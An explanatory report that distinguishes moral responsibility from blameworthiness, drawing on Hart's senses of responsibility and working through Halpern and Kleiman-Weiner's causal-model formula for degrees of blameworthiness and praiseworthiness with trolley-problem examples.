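# Why blameworthiness is only one part of moral responsibility, and what else a complete account needs

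## What do "blameworthy" and "morally responsible" mean?

An agent is morally responsible for an act or outcome when others can rightly attribute it to the agent in moral terms, whether it is good, bad or neither. Blameworthiness is narrower because it applies only when the agent deserves blame. Someone who pulls a swimmer out of a river is morally responsible for the rescue but does not deserve blame for it.

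According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers long discussed moral responsibility mostly as part of the problem of free will. They asked whether anyone could be responsible if the past and the laws of nature together fixed everything people do. Later writers took up questions that arise whatever the answer, such as what a person must have known to be responsible, which capacities a person needs and who has the standing to blame. Computer scientists needed exact definitions because they wanted autonomous systems that could take moral responsibility into account.

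On the encyclopedia's first approximation, to judge someone morally responsible for their behaviour is to attribute certain powers and capacities to them and to see the behaviour as arising, in the right way, from the exercise of those powers and capacities. Praise and blame are further responses that this judgment can make appropriate. Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, perhaps because many of them think being blameworthy involves being liable to sanction, which makes it more pressing to work out when someone is blameworthy.

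People who are morally responsible for a lapse are often also blameworthy for it. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* describes a night guard at a bank who forgets to check whether a door is locked, so that a burglar gets in and steals money. The guard could understand and control his own behaviour, checking the door was his job, and his lapse let the burglar in. He is both morally responsible and blameworthy for the lapse.

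A person can be morally responsible for an act without being blameworthy for it, as when she does damage for a good enough reason. Suppose a passer-by on a hot afternoon sees a small child unconscious in a locked car and breaks the window to get the child out. She knows what she is doing and chooses to do it. The owner of the car can sensibly ask her why she broke the window, and her answer shows that she deserves no blame. But the act is still hers, as it would not be if a stranger had shoved her into the glass. Similarly, a customer who pays for her groceries instead of stealing them acts freely and knowingly, but she deserves no blame, and paying is too minimal to earn praise.

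Not everyone uses "responsible" this broadly. The Stanford entry says only that there may be reason to allow for responsible behaviour that is neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré held in a lecture that people can be responsible even when they are neither morally to blame nor legally liable, but he conceded that others often use the term more narrowly. Reserving "responsible" for people at fault is therefore not a misuse of English. But the narrow usage leaves us without a word for what the guard and the passer-by have in common, which is a good reason to prefer the broad one.

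### Hart's sea captain

"Responsible" has several other uses, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote the best-known catalogue of them. Boxer (2014) notes in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* that Hart wrote eight essays on responsibility but did not try to sort out the word's meanings in full until the eighth. That essay appeared in a law journal in 1967 and in Hart's book *Punishment and Responsibility* the next year.

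Hart illustrated the variety with a story, which Johnson reprints, about a ship's captain. As captain, he was responsible for the people on board. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the ship's sinking. Some people said he was mad, but doctors judged him responsible for what he did. He maintained that winter storms were responsible. A criminal court held him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost. He survived, and is morally responsible for many deaths.

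Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as parent, doctor or ship's master. The captain was responsible for his passengers in this sense before anything had gone wrong. In everyday speech, "moral responsibility" can also mean a forward-looking obligation of this kind, as when someone says that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. This report uses the term differently, for the relation of agents to what they have already done.

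The drunkenness and the storms were competing candidates for causal responsibility, which means having brought something about. Both weather and small children can be causally responsible for things. Johnson gives the example of a driver who fails to stop at a stop sign because she has a heart attack. Her failure to stop is causally responsible for the accident, but she may not be blameworthy at all.

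The two courts imposed liability-responsibility on the captain, who had to face punishment and pay damages. This kind of responsibility usually accompanies fault, but under strict liability a company can owe compensation for a defect in its product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

The doctors found that the captain had capacity-responsibility, the ability to reason and to understand and control one's own conduct. A person who lacks this ability is not an appropriate target of blame.

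Blameworthiness, on Johnson's account, combines three of these senses. A blameworthy person typically had the capacity, did something they were not supposed to do (such as neglecting the duties of a role), and thereby caused some harm. The bank guard meets all three conditions. The driver with the heart attack clearly meets only the causal one, since she had no control over the car at the time.

The story ends with the captain's moral responsibility for the deaths, which has no separate place in Hart's list of four. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to accidents involving machines, adds moral responsibility as a separate kind, and divides it in two using a distinction by the philosopher Gary Watson. A person can be morally responsible for an occurrence as its author, which Watson called attributability, or as someone liable to moral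 sanction for it, which he called accountability. The division fits the case of the broken car window well, since the passer-by is the author of the damage but no one would be right to sanction her for it. Porter and colleagues deny both kinds to AI systems, on the ground that such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. A machine can still cause a collision and have tasks, but on their view it has no duties.

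Other writers count differently. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts, and Hart's contemporary Joel Feinberg arrived at ten or eleven. The exact number matters less than Gardner's objection to both Hart and Feinberg in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008). He thinks they made too much of blame and the other consequences of wrongdoing, and so misjudged something more basic, a rational being's ability to explain itself by offering a justification or an excuse. The passer-by exercises this ability when she answers the owner of the car. The guard exercises it too, even if he can offer only a bad excuse.

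### Where the claim comes from

The claim that blameworthiness is only one part of moral responsibility took its present form in computer science. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner observed that when people hold someone morally responsible, they seem to consider causality, degree of blameworthiness and intention. Halpern had already developed a formal definition of causality with Judea Pearl, and he and Kleiman-Weiner defined the other two components. They did not give a formula for moral responsibility itself, because it was not clear to them how to combine intention and blame.

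A year later, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the measure from single agents to groups. In their conclusion, they called blameworthiness one important component of moral responsibility, "though not the whole story".

Neither paper argues for this at length. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner appeal to a general agreement among psychologists that causality, blameworthiness and intention all matter, and then give their definitions. Their definition of blameworthiness differs slightly from the word's ordinary meaning. Their degree of blameworthiness is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on what the agent believed, or ought to have believed, before acting about the effects and costs of the available actions. They treat whether the harm occurred, and whether the agent caused it, as a separate question of causality. Johnson's account of the ordinary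 notion, by contrast, includes causation.

A second mismatch arises when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count this person fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think it reasonable to divert the trolley. They remark that their use of "blameworthy" is perhaps closer to what others mean by "responsible", since some would say that the person deserves no blame for the death but is definitely responsible for it. Friedenberg and Halpern likewise warn that their notion matches at best one of the ways people talk about blame.

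So the claim can mean two things, and they need different support. If it is about the number, it is true almost by construction, because the number doesn't depend on intention or on what actually happened. If it is about deserved blame, it is a philosophical thesis that depends on cases like that of the broken window. We avoid much confusion if we use "blameworthy" on its own only in its ordinary sense, deserving blame, and always call the number the degree of blameworthiness.

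### The trolley lever as a causal model

Both papers are based on causal models, which are sets of variables and equations for working out what would happen if any variable had a different value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce the idea with the trolley problem, a thought experiment they take from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. An agent can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man.

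Three variables are enough to describe this. The action variable A stands for what the agent does: A = 1 if the agent pulls the lever, and A = 0 if not. There are two outcome variables. O₁ is 1 if the five people die and 0 if they live, and O₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies and 0 if he lives. Two equations connect them:

O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

If the agent does nothing, A is 0, so O₁ is 1 (the five die) and O₂ is 0 (the man lives). If the agent pulls the lever, O₁ and O₂ both flip.

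Whether the agent pulls the lever depends on factors outside the model, such as the agent's temperament or upbringing, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent with exogenous variables. A context, written u, gives each of these variables a value. A model M and a context u form a causal setting, (M, u). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow no loops, in which two variables would influence each other, so one can solve the equations in order, and every causal setting yields exactly one course of events.

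An equation in a causal model runs in one direction. O₂ = A means that the lever determines the fate of the man on the side track, and his fate has no effect on the lever. This direction matters when we intervene on a variable, which means setting it to a chosen value from outside and overriding whatever would normally determine it. Formally, we replace the variable's equation with the chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged.

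Suppose the agent has pulled the lever, and a bystander drags the man clear just in time. This is an intervention that sets O₂ to 0. It replaces the equation O₂ = A with O₂ = 0 and changes nothing else, so the lever is still pulled and the five are still alive. But someone who knows only the original model, with no bystander in it, and hears that the man survived should conclude that the agent never pulled the lever and that the five are dead. Setting a variable to a value is therefore different from learning that it has that value, and a question about what an agent could have changed is always about setting a variable.

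The most important intervention for responsibility is on the action variable. Halpern and his co-authors write [A ← a]φ for the statement that if the agent performed action a, the outcome φ would result. In the trolley model, [A ← 1](O₂ = 1) is true, since pulling the lever would kill the man, and [A ← 0](O₂ = 1) is false. An outcome φ can also combine several such facts with "and", "or" and "not". If φ is "at least one person dies" (O₁ = 1 or O₂ = 1), then φ is true whatever the agent does. The agent can affect who dies but not whether anyone dies, so we always need to say which outcome a judgment of responsibility is about.

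A model this small leaves out most of what Hart distinguished. Its variables are the same whether the person at the lever is a signalman on duty, a passing tourist or a four-year-old. But the signalman has a role that the tourist lacks, and the child does not yet have the capacities of either adult. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also set aside the problem of free will and assume that agents always have a choice.

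### What an epistemic state adds

Real agents are unsure how the world works and what circumstances they are in, which the equations alone don't capture. An epistemic state represents this uncertainty with a set K of causal settings the agent considers possible and a probability distribution Pr over K. Both describe the agent's beliefs before acting.

If the lever is old and the agent thinks it has a 90% chance of working, K contains two causal settings. In one, with probability 0.9, the equations are those above. In the other, with probability 0.1, the lever has rusted through, and the five die and the man lives whatever the agent does. The probability of an outcome under an action is the sum of the probabilities of the settings in which that action would lead to that outcome. If the agent leaves the lever alone, the five die in both settings, so the probability of their deaths is 1. If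 the agent pulls it, they die only in the setting with the rusted lever, so the probability falls to 0.1. For the man on the side track, pulling the lever raises the probability of death from 0 to 0.9.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also include a utility function in the epistemic state. This function assigns a number to each complete course of events according to how much the agent prefers it. If every death counts as −1 and nothing else matters, leaving the lever alone has an expected utility of −5. Pulling it has an expected utility of −1.4, because it leads to one death with probability 0.9 and five deaths with probability 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need utilities to define intention and the cost of an action. Friedenberg and Halpern, who do not deal with intention and treat cost as a separate function, leave utilities out.

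We can use either the agent's own probabilities or those the agent ought to have had, and the latter are better for a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe. The degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the agent's choice made the outcome than the alternative would have. Leaving the old lever alone, for example, makes the deaths of the five more likely by 0.9 than pulling it would. The degree of blameworthiness is that difference, reduced if pulling the lever would have demanded more of the agent than doing nothing.

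## How is a degree of blameworthiness calculated?

An agent often has more than one alternative. To calculate a degree of blameworthiness, we choose an outcome, compare the agent's action with each alternative, and take the highest result.

### The change in probability

Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write δ (delta) for how much more likely φ is to result from a than from a′:

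δ = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ))

Both probabilities come from the epistemic state. If the alternative would have made the outcome just as likely or likelier, δ is 0.

In their variant of the trolley problem, six people die if the agent leaves the lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies only with probability 0.2. If the agent leaves the lever alone, δ is 1 − 1 = 0 for the deaths of the five, because they die either way, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the death of the sixth.

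So the agent has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for five of the deaths, even though a better action was available. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that a better alternative matters only if it is better in a way that affects the outcome in question. They compare this to how a prosecutor typically considers which outcomes a defendant is blameworthy for before choosing the charges.

As with the ordinary lever, δ depends on how the outcome is worded. It is 0 for "at least one person dies" but 0.8 for "all six die".

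Other researchers use the same subtraction without calling the result blame. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, points out that δ is the Eells measure of causal strength, restricted to positive values. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a self-driving vehicle at a T-junction. The vehicle is certain to arrive late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of arriving late if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

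Neither paper includes the cost of the alternative in this number. Beckers regards blame as a stronger notion than responsibility and leaves costs to a future theory of blame. Mu and Najib include costs in the agent's payoff, which the agent weighs against its responsibility when deciding what to do. If turning right had a very high cost, the vehicle might have good reason to turn left, but its responsibility for being late would still be 0.8.

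### Bob, Tom and the cost of the alternative

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do include cost, and they use an example to explain why. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he did nothing, and Tom died. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, the highest possible value. If blameworthiness depended only on δ, Bob would be as blameworthy as someone who let Tom die to avoid getting his shoes wet. But we don't usually blame people for refusing to die for someone else.

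Death is the extreme case. The cost of an action can also be the time it takes, the mental effort or the emotional strain. To put a number on it, whoever builds the model picks out some action-cost variables, which describe features of the action such as how dangerous or difficult it is. The expected cost of an action a is then:

c(a) = the sum, over all causal settings (M, u) in K, of Pr(M, u) × (U(w) − U(wₐ))

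Here U is the agent's utility function and w is the complete course of events in that setting. The course of events wₐ is the same as w except that the action-cost variables have the values that a would give them. We change only the burdensome features of the situation, measure how much utility the agent loses, and average the loss over everything the agent considers possible.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no costs for the six-person case, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the lever is hot, and the agent has a 50% chance of burning a hand if they pull it. A burn would lower the agent's utility by 60, and leaving the lever alone has no cost. The expected cost of pulling is 0.5 × 60 = 30.

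### The formula

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to one alternative a′, is:

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

N sets how much cost matters and must be larger than the cost of any available action. The fraction is 1 when the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, and it shrinks as the extra cost grows. It can also be written as 1 − (extra cost / N), so doubling the extra cost has the same effect as halving N.

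With the hot lever and N = 100, the agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 × (100 − 30) / 100 = 0.56 relative to pulling the lever. If pulling is the only alternative, 0.56 is also the agent's overall degree for the sixth person's death.

The agent might also have a third option, shouting a warning, which has no cost and halves the sixth person's risk of dying from 1 to 0.5. Relative to shouting, δ is 0.5 and there is no extra cost, so the degree is 0.5. The overall degree is the maximum over the alternatives, so it stays at 0.56.

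If N is 50 instead, the figure for pulling falls to 0.8 × (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.32. The figure for shouting stays at 0.5, because N only affects options with an extra cost. Shouting now has the higher figure, so the degree of blameworthiness is 0.5. The two figures are equal when N is 80.

| N | Relative to pulling | Relative to shouting | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
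| 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.776 | 0.5 | 0.776 |

Taking the maximum seems right here, because an agent who did nothing can't escape blame by pointing out that the lever was hot when a shout would have helped. It also means that an extra option can raise the agent's degree of blameworthiness but never lower it.

An alternative's cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness only if it is higher than the cost of what the agent did. Someone who goes to great trouble to poison a neighbour is no less blameworthy for it, because leaving the neighbour alone would have been less trouble. The fraction is 1 in that case, so the degree of blameworthiness is δ.

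The formula also explains why someone who diverts the trolley in the ordinary trolley problem has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track. If they had left the lever alone, the man would have been certain to live, so δ is 1, and leaving a lever alone takes no effort. Five people would have died, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not count that as a cost. They require that performing an action never improves things as measured by the action-cost variables. Whether the five die can't be one of those variables, because pulling the lever would improve it.

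Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, use a broader notion of cost. They built software that learns models of moral decisions from data, and they define an action's cost as the negative of its whole expected utility. If every death counts as −1, leaving the lever alone costs 5 and diverting the trolley costs 1, a difference of 4. With N = 10 (again a constructed value), the degree for the one death drops from 1 to 0.6. This is closer to how most people see the case. But "cost" no longer means a burden on the person who has to act, as it did for Bob.

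### How much should cost count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that how far cost should reduce the degree is "somewhat subjective", and they expect N to vary with the situation. When N is very large, cost hardly matters and the degree approaches δ. When N is barely above the cost of the most expensive action, the degree for refusing to take that action is close to 0.

Bob's case shows how much depends on the choice of N. Suppose the cost of his death is 1,000 units of utility. His degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is then about 0.001 if N is 1,001, 0.5 if N is 2,000 and 0.9 if N is 10,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark, correctly, that if we take costs seriously, we won't find Bob particularly blameworthy. But in the formula, taking costs seriously just means choosing an N close to 1,000. The story is a good reason to include cost in some form, but it gives no independent way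 of finding N. Anyone who thinks Bob should have died for Tom can choose a large N and get a high degree of blameworthiness.

Since N has to exceed every cost, the fraction never reaches 0. Someone who declines an alternative that would have made the outcome less likely is therefore blameworthy to some degree, however terrible that alternative is. Hammond and Belle's trolley experiment produced an example of this. They asked people whether, in various trolley cases, they would do nothing, flip a switch that works with probability 0.6, push whoever is on the side track in front of the trolley (which works with probability 0.8), or jump in front of it themselves and save everyone else.

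With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the software correctly gave someone who flipped the switch a degree of 0 for the five deaths relative to doing nothing, but the overall degree was 0.307. Flipping the switch leaves a 0.4 chance that the five die, and pushing would have cut this only to 0.2, so that comparison can contribute at most about 0.2. The rest almost certainly comes from the option of jumping. So someone who tried to save five strangers gets a degree of about 0.3 for not dying in the attempt, which few people would blame them for at all. A version of the formula in which a great enough sacrifice reduced the degree to exactly 0 would handle this case better.

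The formula also has no term for how bad the outcome is. With N = 100, the risk of a burnt hand reduces the agent's degree of blameworthiness by 30% whether pulling the lever would have protected a person or an umbrella. Most of us think a burn is a better excuse for losing an umbrella than for letting someone die. We can get this result by using a smaller N for the umbrella, and perhaps this is part of what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind when they expect N to depend on the situation. But they offer no rule for choosing N, so the choice requires a good deal of moral judgment before the formula can be used.

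Later writers have kept the basic idea but changed how they treat N. Friedenberg and Halpern call it a "balance parameter" and suggest that society may sometimes want to replace the individual's own N and cost function with more reasonable ones. Otherwise, an agent who finds every small effort unbearable could be judged much less blameworthy for refusing to make a phone call. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses the same formula but calls N a measure of "cost-sensitivity", which is misleading because a larger N makes the result less sensitive to cost.

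*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) keeps δ but replaces the fraction with a general discount factor, which can be any function of the two expected costs that gives a value above 0 and no higher than 1. The paper applies this formula to organisations that let an AI system make the decisions it is confident about and send the rest to a human reviewer. Here δ is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision compared with having humans decide everything, and the discount reflects the savings from needing less human work. This makes the formula more flexible, but someone still has to choose the function. It also extends the idea behind Bob's excuse to a very different case, such as an organisation that saves money on grading essays.

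### Where do the probabilities and utilities come from?

The calculation so far assumes we have the agent's probabilities and utilities, or those the agent ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have complete sets of either, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. They expect even less agreement about the probabilities and utilities of a "reasonable" person.

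Hammond and Belle tried to learn the missing numbers from people's choices. They assumed that how often people make a decision is proportional to its expected utility. They checked this against data from a management game with over 1,000 participants, who reported their strategies and how happy they were with the results. There was no obvious positive linear relationship between how often players used a strategy and how happy it made them. Hammond and Belle don't regard the assumption as refuted. They suggest that players may have had too few rounds to learn what worked, may have reported their strategies inaccurately, or may have had little influence on the result. But people outside the laboratory face the same difficulties, so the result is still a problem for inferring utilities from behaviour.

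Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, as one remedy for future work, using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the agent at the hot lever knows only that pulling it would leave the sixth person with a chance of dying somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. With N = 100, the degree of blameworthiness relative to pulling then ranges from 0.35 to 0.63. Shouting still gives 0.5, so the overall degree lies between 0.5 and 0.63, a range that is less tidy than a single number but more accurately reflects what the agent knew.

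Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also doubt whether maximising expected utility is always the right way to decide. Under another rule, maximin, an agent chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. They don't work out how maximin would affect their measure, but one natural change would be to use each action's worst possible cost instead of its average cost. The cost of pulling the hot lever would then be 60, not 30, and with N = 100 the figure for pulling would fall from 0.56 to 0.32. Shouting would then determine the degree of blameworthiness instead. So the choice of decision rule can change both the degree and the alternative it depends on.

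### The number does not depend on what happens next

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the degree of blameworthiness "purely prospective" because it depends only on the situation before the agent acts. It is the same whether or not any harm follows.

Suppose two agents each face the hot lever and shout a warning instead of pulling it. In one case the sixth person hears the warning and jumps clear. In the other the sixth person doesn't hear it and dies. The chance of death was 0.5 with shouting and would have been 0.2 with pulling, so δ is 0.3. Pulling would have cost 30 more, so with N = 100 the degree of blameworthiness is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Both agents have this degree for the sixth person's death, even though the sixth person survived in the first case. An agent who pulls the lever has a degree of 0, even if the sixth person dies anyway.

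The degree of blameworthiness does not depend on how things turn out, so an agent can use it when deciding what to do. Before acting, the agent can calculate that its degree for this death would be 0.56 if it did nothing, 0.21 if it shouted and 0 if it pulled.

Halpern had taken a similar approach in an earlier paper with Hana Chockler, *Responsibility and blame* (2004). The paper defines a "degree of blame" that also depends on what the agent believed before acting, and a separate "degree of responsibility" that depends on what the act in fact contributed. For example, if a marksman is certain that he doesn't have the live bullet, but he does, his degree of blame for the death is 0 and his degree of responsibility is 1. If he is certain that he has it, but he doesn't, his degree of blame is 1 and his degree of responsibility is 0.

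## Why is blameworthiness not the whole of responsibility?

Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley, although the measure gives a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the one death. Whether this counts against the measure depends on how blameworthiness relates to moral responsibility, on which there are three main views.

### Ingredient, verdict or presupposition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as an ingredient of responsibility, alongside causality and intention. They also write that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if they deserve blame for it. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody is responsible for anything good, such as pulling a swimmer out of a river, which they can't mean because they go on to discuss praise for good outcomes. Their claim is more plausible if "deserving blame" only means having a degree of blameworthiness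 above 0. On that reading, the claim is that people are not responsible for outcomes they had no way of making less likely.

Many philosophers think of blameworthiness as a verdict on someone who is already responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blame may follow when we judge a person responsible for something wrong or bad, and praise when we judge them responsible for something right or good. Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* starts from the common formulation that a person is blameworthy for an act if and only if it is appropriate to blame them for it. To know what blameworthiness requires, we therefore need to know what blame is and when it is appropriate.

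Pamela Hieronymi and Peter Graham give one answer, which Carlsson rejects. They think of blame as an emotion (resentment, indignation or guilt) that is appropriate when it is accurate. Fear of a tiger, for example, is accurate because tigers are dangerous. On Graham's version, resentment is accurate when the other person has violated a moral requirement of respect. Carlsson objects that a small child can violate such a requirement, but it would not be appropriate to resent the child. The objection suggests that we can't explain blameworthiness without first saying who is a responsible agent. Carlsson's own view is that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty.

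Beckers holds that responsibility is a weaker notion that both blame and praise presuppose. His general scheme counts an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that a different action would have avoided responsibility for it. None of these conditions depends on whether the outcome was good or bad. A theory of blame would have to consider that, as well as whether the outcome was better or worse than the one it prevented, what the agent lost by acting, and possibly what the agent intended.

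Beckers and the philosophers agree that responsibility comes before blame or praise. They differ mainly in scope, since Beckers deals only with responsibility for outcomes and assumes that the agent has control.

### Two people who divert a trolley

Suppose Anna diverts a trolley to save five people, knowing it will kill a man on the side track. Ben pulls a similar lever, but nobody is on his main track. He knows the trolley will kill a man on the side track, and he pulls the lever because he enjoys the clank it makes. He has nothing against the man and would have been just as happy if the man had survived.

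Anna and Ben each caused a man's death, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for it, and neither intended it. Roughly, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome. Anna and Ben would each have pulled the lever whether or not it affected the man.

So Anna and Ben are alike in causality, degree of blameworthiness and intention regarding the man's death, but Anna did something most people consider permissible and Ben did something appalling.

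A defender of the three components could correctly point out that the two acts also differ in their other outcomes. Anna saved five people, as she intended, while the only other outcome of Ben's act was a noise. A causal model can represent this difference, but none of the three components weighs the five lives against the one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a traditional rule that does, the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects if the good effects outweigh them. They discuss it as part of a theory of which acts are permissible, separate from their measure of blameworthiness.

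The five were certain to live if Anna pulled the lever and certain to die if she didn't, so the formula also gives her a "degree of blameworthiness" of 1 for their survival. It would be absurd to blame her for saving them, but the formula doesn't distinguish a rescue from a death.

People's judgments about trolley cases depend on things that don't affect the degree of blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite 2015 experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in which more participants judged it permissible to pull the lever when more people were on the main track. When only one person was on the main track, participants found it more permissible to pull the lever if that person was the agent's brother rather than a stranger. In all these versions, the degree of blameworthiness for the death on the side track is 1.

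The philosophers' accounts of blame easily distinguish Anna from Ben. Ben clearly violated respect by treating a man's life as worth less than a pleasant sound. Anna did not, if she diverted the trolley only because five people would otherwise have died. Carlsson proposes a practical test: if we know someone is blameworthy, we should know there is at least a provisional case for expressing blame to them. There is such a case for reproaching Ben, but not Anna.

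Anna is morally responsible for the man's death without being blameworthy for it. She might feel terrible about it for years, and we would find it strange if she felt nothing. Her friends would probably tell her that she doesn't deserve to feel guilty, but they would be wrong to say that his death had nothing to do with her.

Some people think it is wrong to divert the trolley, because doing so kills someone who was in no danger. If they are right, Anna may be blameworthy after all, and we need a different example. We can use the passer-by who breaks a car window to rescue a child, since hardly anyone thinks she acted wrongly.

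### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of the dispute is verbal, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit when they say that others might prefer the word "responsible". The psychologist Bernard Weiner, for example, uses similar components but names them differently. He distinguishes causality, responsibility and blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that his "responsibility" corresponds roughly to their blameworthiness, and his "blame" to their blameworthiness together with intention. In their own account, blameworthiness and intention are both parts of responsibility.

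Later papers on AI also differ in their usage. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin attribute responsibility to humans and AI systems by calculating degrees of blameworthiness. Beckers thinks the same measure is, for practical purposes, very similar to an epistemic condition on responsibility, which specifies what the agent must have believed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree with Beckers about a lot, apart from the labels. Since cost can never reduce a degree of blameworthiness to 0, the degree is above 0 exactly when some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Beckers uses this condition to define responsibility in the spirit of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if their action caused it and some alternative would have made it less likely. Anna is then responsible both for the man's death and for the survival of the five, which seems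 right. Beckers thinks the definition misses some cases, such as a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot, but he keeps the condition as the main part of his own account.

The accounts still disagree substantively about cost. Bob would have had to die to save Tom, so if we take cost into account, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is close to 0. If responsibility depends partly on degree of blameworthiness, it seems to follow that Bob is hardly responsible for the death. On Beckers's view, the cost matters only when we ask whether Bob deserves blame.

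Beckers's view is better here. Bob knew that Tom would die, could have prevented it and decided not to. If Tom's sister asked him why he did nothing, he couldn't reply that it was no concern of his. He would have to say that he would have died saving Tom. This is an excellent answer, but he owes her one only because letting Tom die was his choice.

Two people can be equally responsible for their good acts even if one act is more admirable. Suppose one person saves a family by phoning the fire brigade, and another saves a family by running into a burning house. The second person's act is more admirable because she took a much greater risk, but both people can be equally responsible for the lives they saved.

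How much a person would suffer or lose by resisting pressure affects how much blame or praise they deserve, but we should not use it to decide whether they are responsible. There may be an exception when the pressure is so extreme that they lose control of what they do. Even then, the hardship of resisting matters only because it caused the loss of control.

### Why praise needs its own formula

Even if responsibility comes before both blame and praise, we can't measure praiseworthiness by applying the formula for blameworthiness to good outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, which would have made Tom less likely to live, so the formula gives Bob a degree of 1 for Tom's survival, even though nobody deserves praise just for not shooting someone.

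Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the agent's action with a single default action rather than with every alternative. The default is the standard or expected action, which is often doing nothing. Bob did the default action, so he made no difference compared with it and gets no praise. Similarly, a customer who pays for her groceries gets no praise if paying is the default.

"Expected" can mean either what people usually do or what they ought to do. For example, a squad of soldiers might be ordered to shoot their prisoners, one prisoner per soldier. All of them fire except one, who refuses, and his prisoner survives. Compared with what soldiers in such a squad usually do, his refusal made all the difference to the prisoner's survival, but compared with what he ought to do, it made none, because he only did his duty. Most of us would praise him, so the first reading works better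 here.

For a lifeguard who makes a routine rescue, going in is the better default because her job requires it. If the default were doing nothing, she would get as much credit as a bystander who made the same sacrifice to rescue someone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no general rule for choosing the default, so whoever builds the model has to decide what we can ask of people in a given position.

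An agent deserves less blame if the alternative would have required a greater sacrifice, but more praise if their own action required a greater sacrifice than the default. We admire people who risk their lives for others more than people who help at no risk.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent deserves praise for a good outcome only if the agent intended it. A burglar who wakes a family by breaking in, and so saves them from a gas leak, deserves no praise for saving them. Blame does not require intention, since we can blame a careless driver for an unintended accident.

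They try to combine these ideas in one formula. It starts from δ, which is now how much more likely the action made the good outcome than the default would have. If the action cost more than the default, the formula should then add a fraction of the gap between δ and 1, and this fraction should grow with the action's cost. A number M sets how much cost matters, as N does for blameworthiness.

For example, someone swims out to a drowning child and raises the child's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.8, so δ is 0.5. Swimming out costs 20 more than staying on the beach, and M is 100. This extra cost is a fifth of M, so we would expect to add a fifth of the remaining 0.5 to δ, giving a degree of praiseworthiness of 0.6.

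The formula in the preprint gives a different result. When no cheaper action would have worked as well, it reduces to:

δ + (1 − δ) × (M + extra cost) / M

For the swimmer this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner chose this form to keep the degree from going above 1. If the rescue had no extra cost, the result would be 1, but they say it should be δ, which is 0.5. The formula also gives less effective actions a higher degree. An action that has a cost of 20 and raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 gets 1.18, compared with the swimmer's 1.1.

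We can correct all three faults by removing the first M from the fraction:

δ + (1 − δ) × extra cost / M

This is probably close to what they meant, since they say they want a function that rises to 1 as the cost grows. It stays below 1 if δ is below 1 and M is larger than any extra cost. The table compares the two versions with M = 100.

| δ | Extra cost | Formula in the preprint | Corrected formula |
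|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
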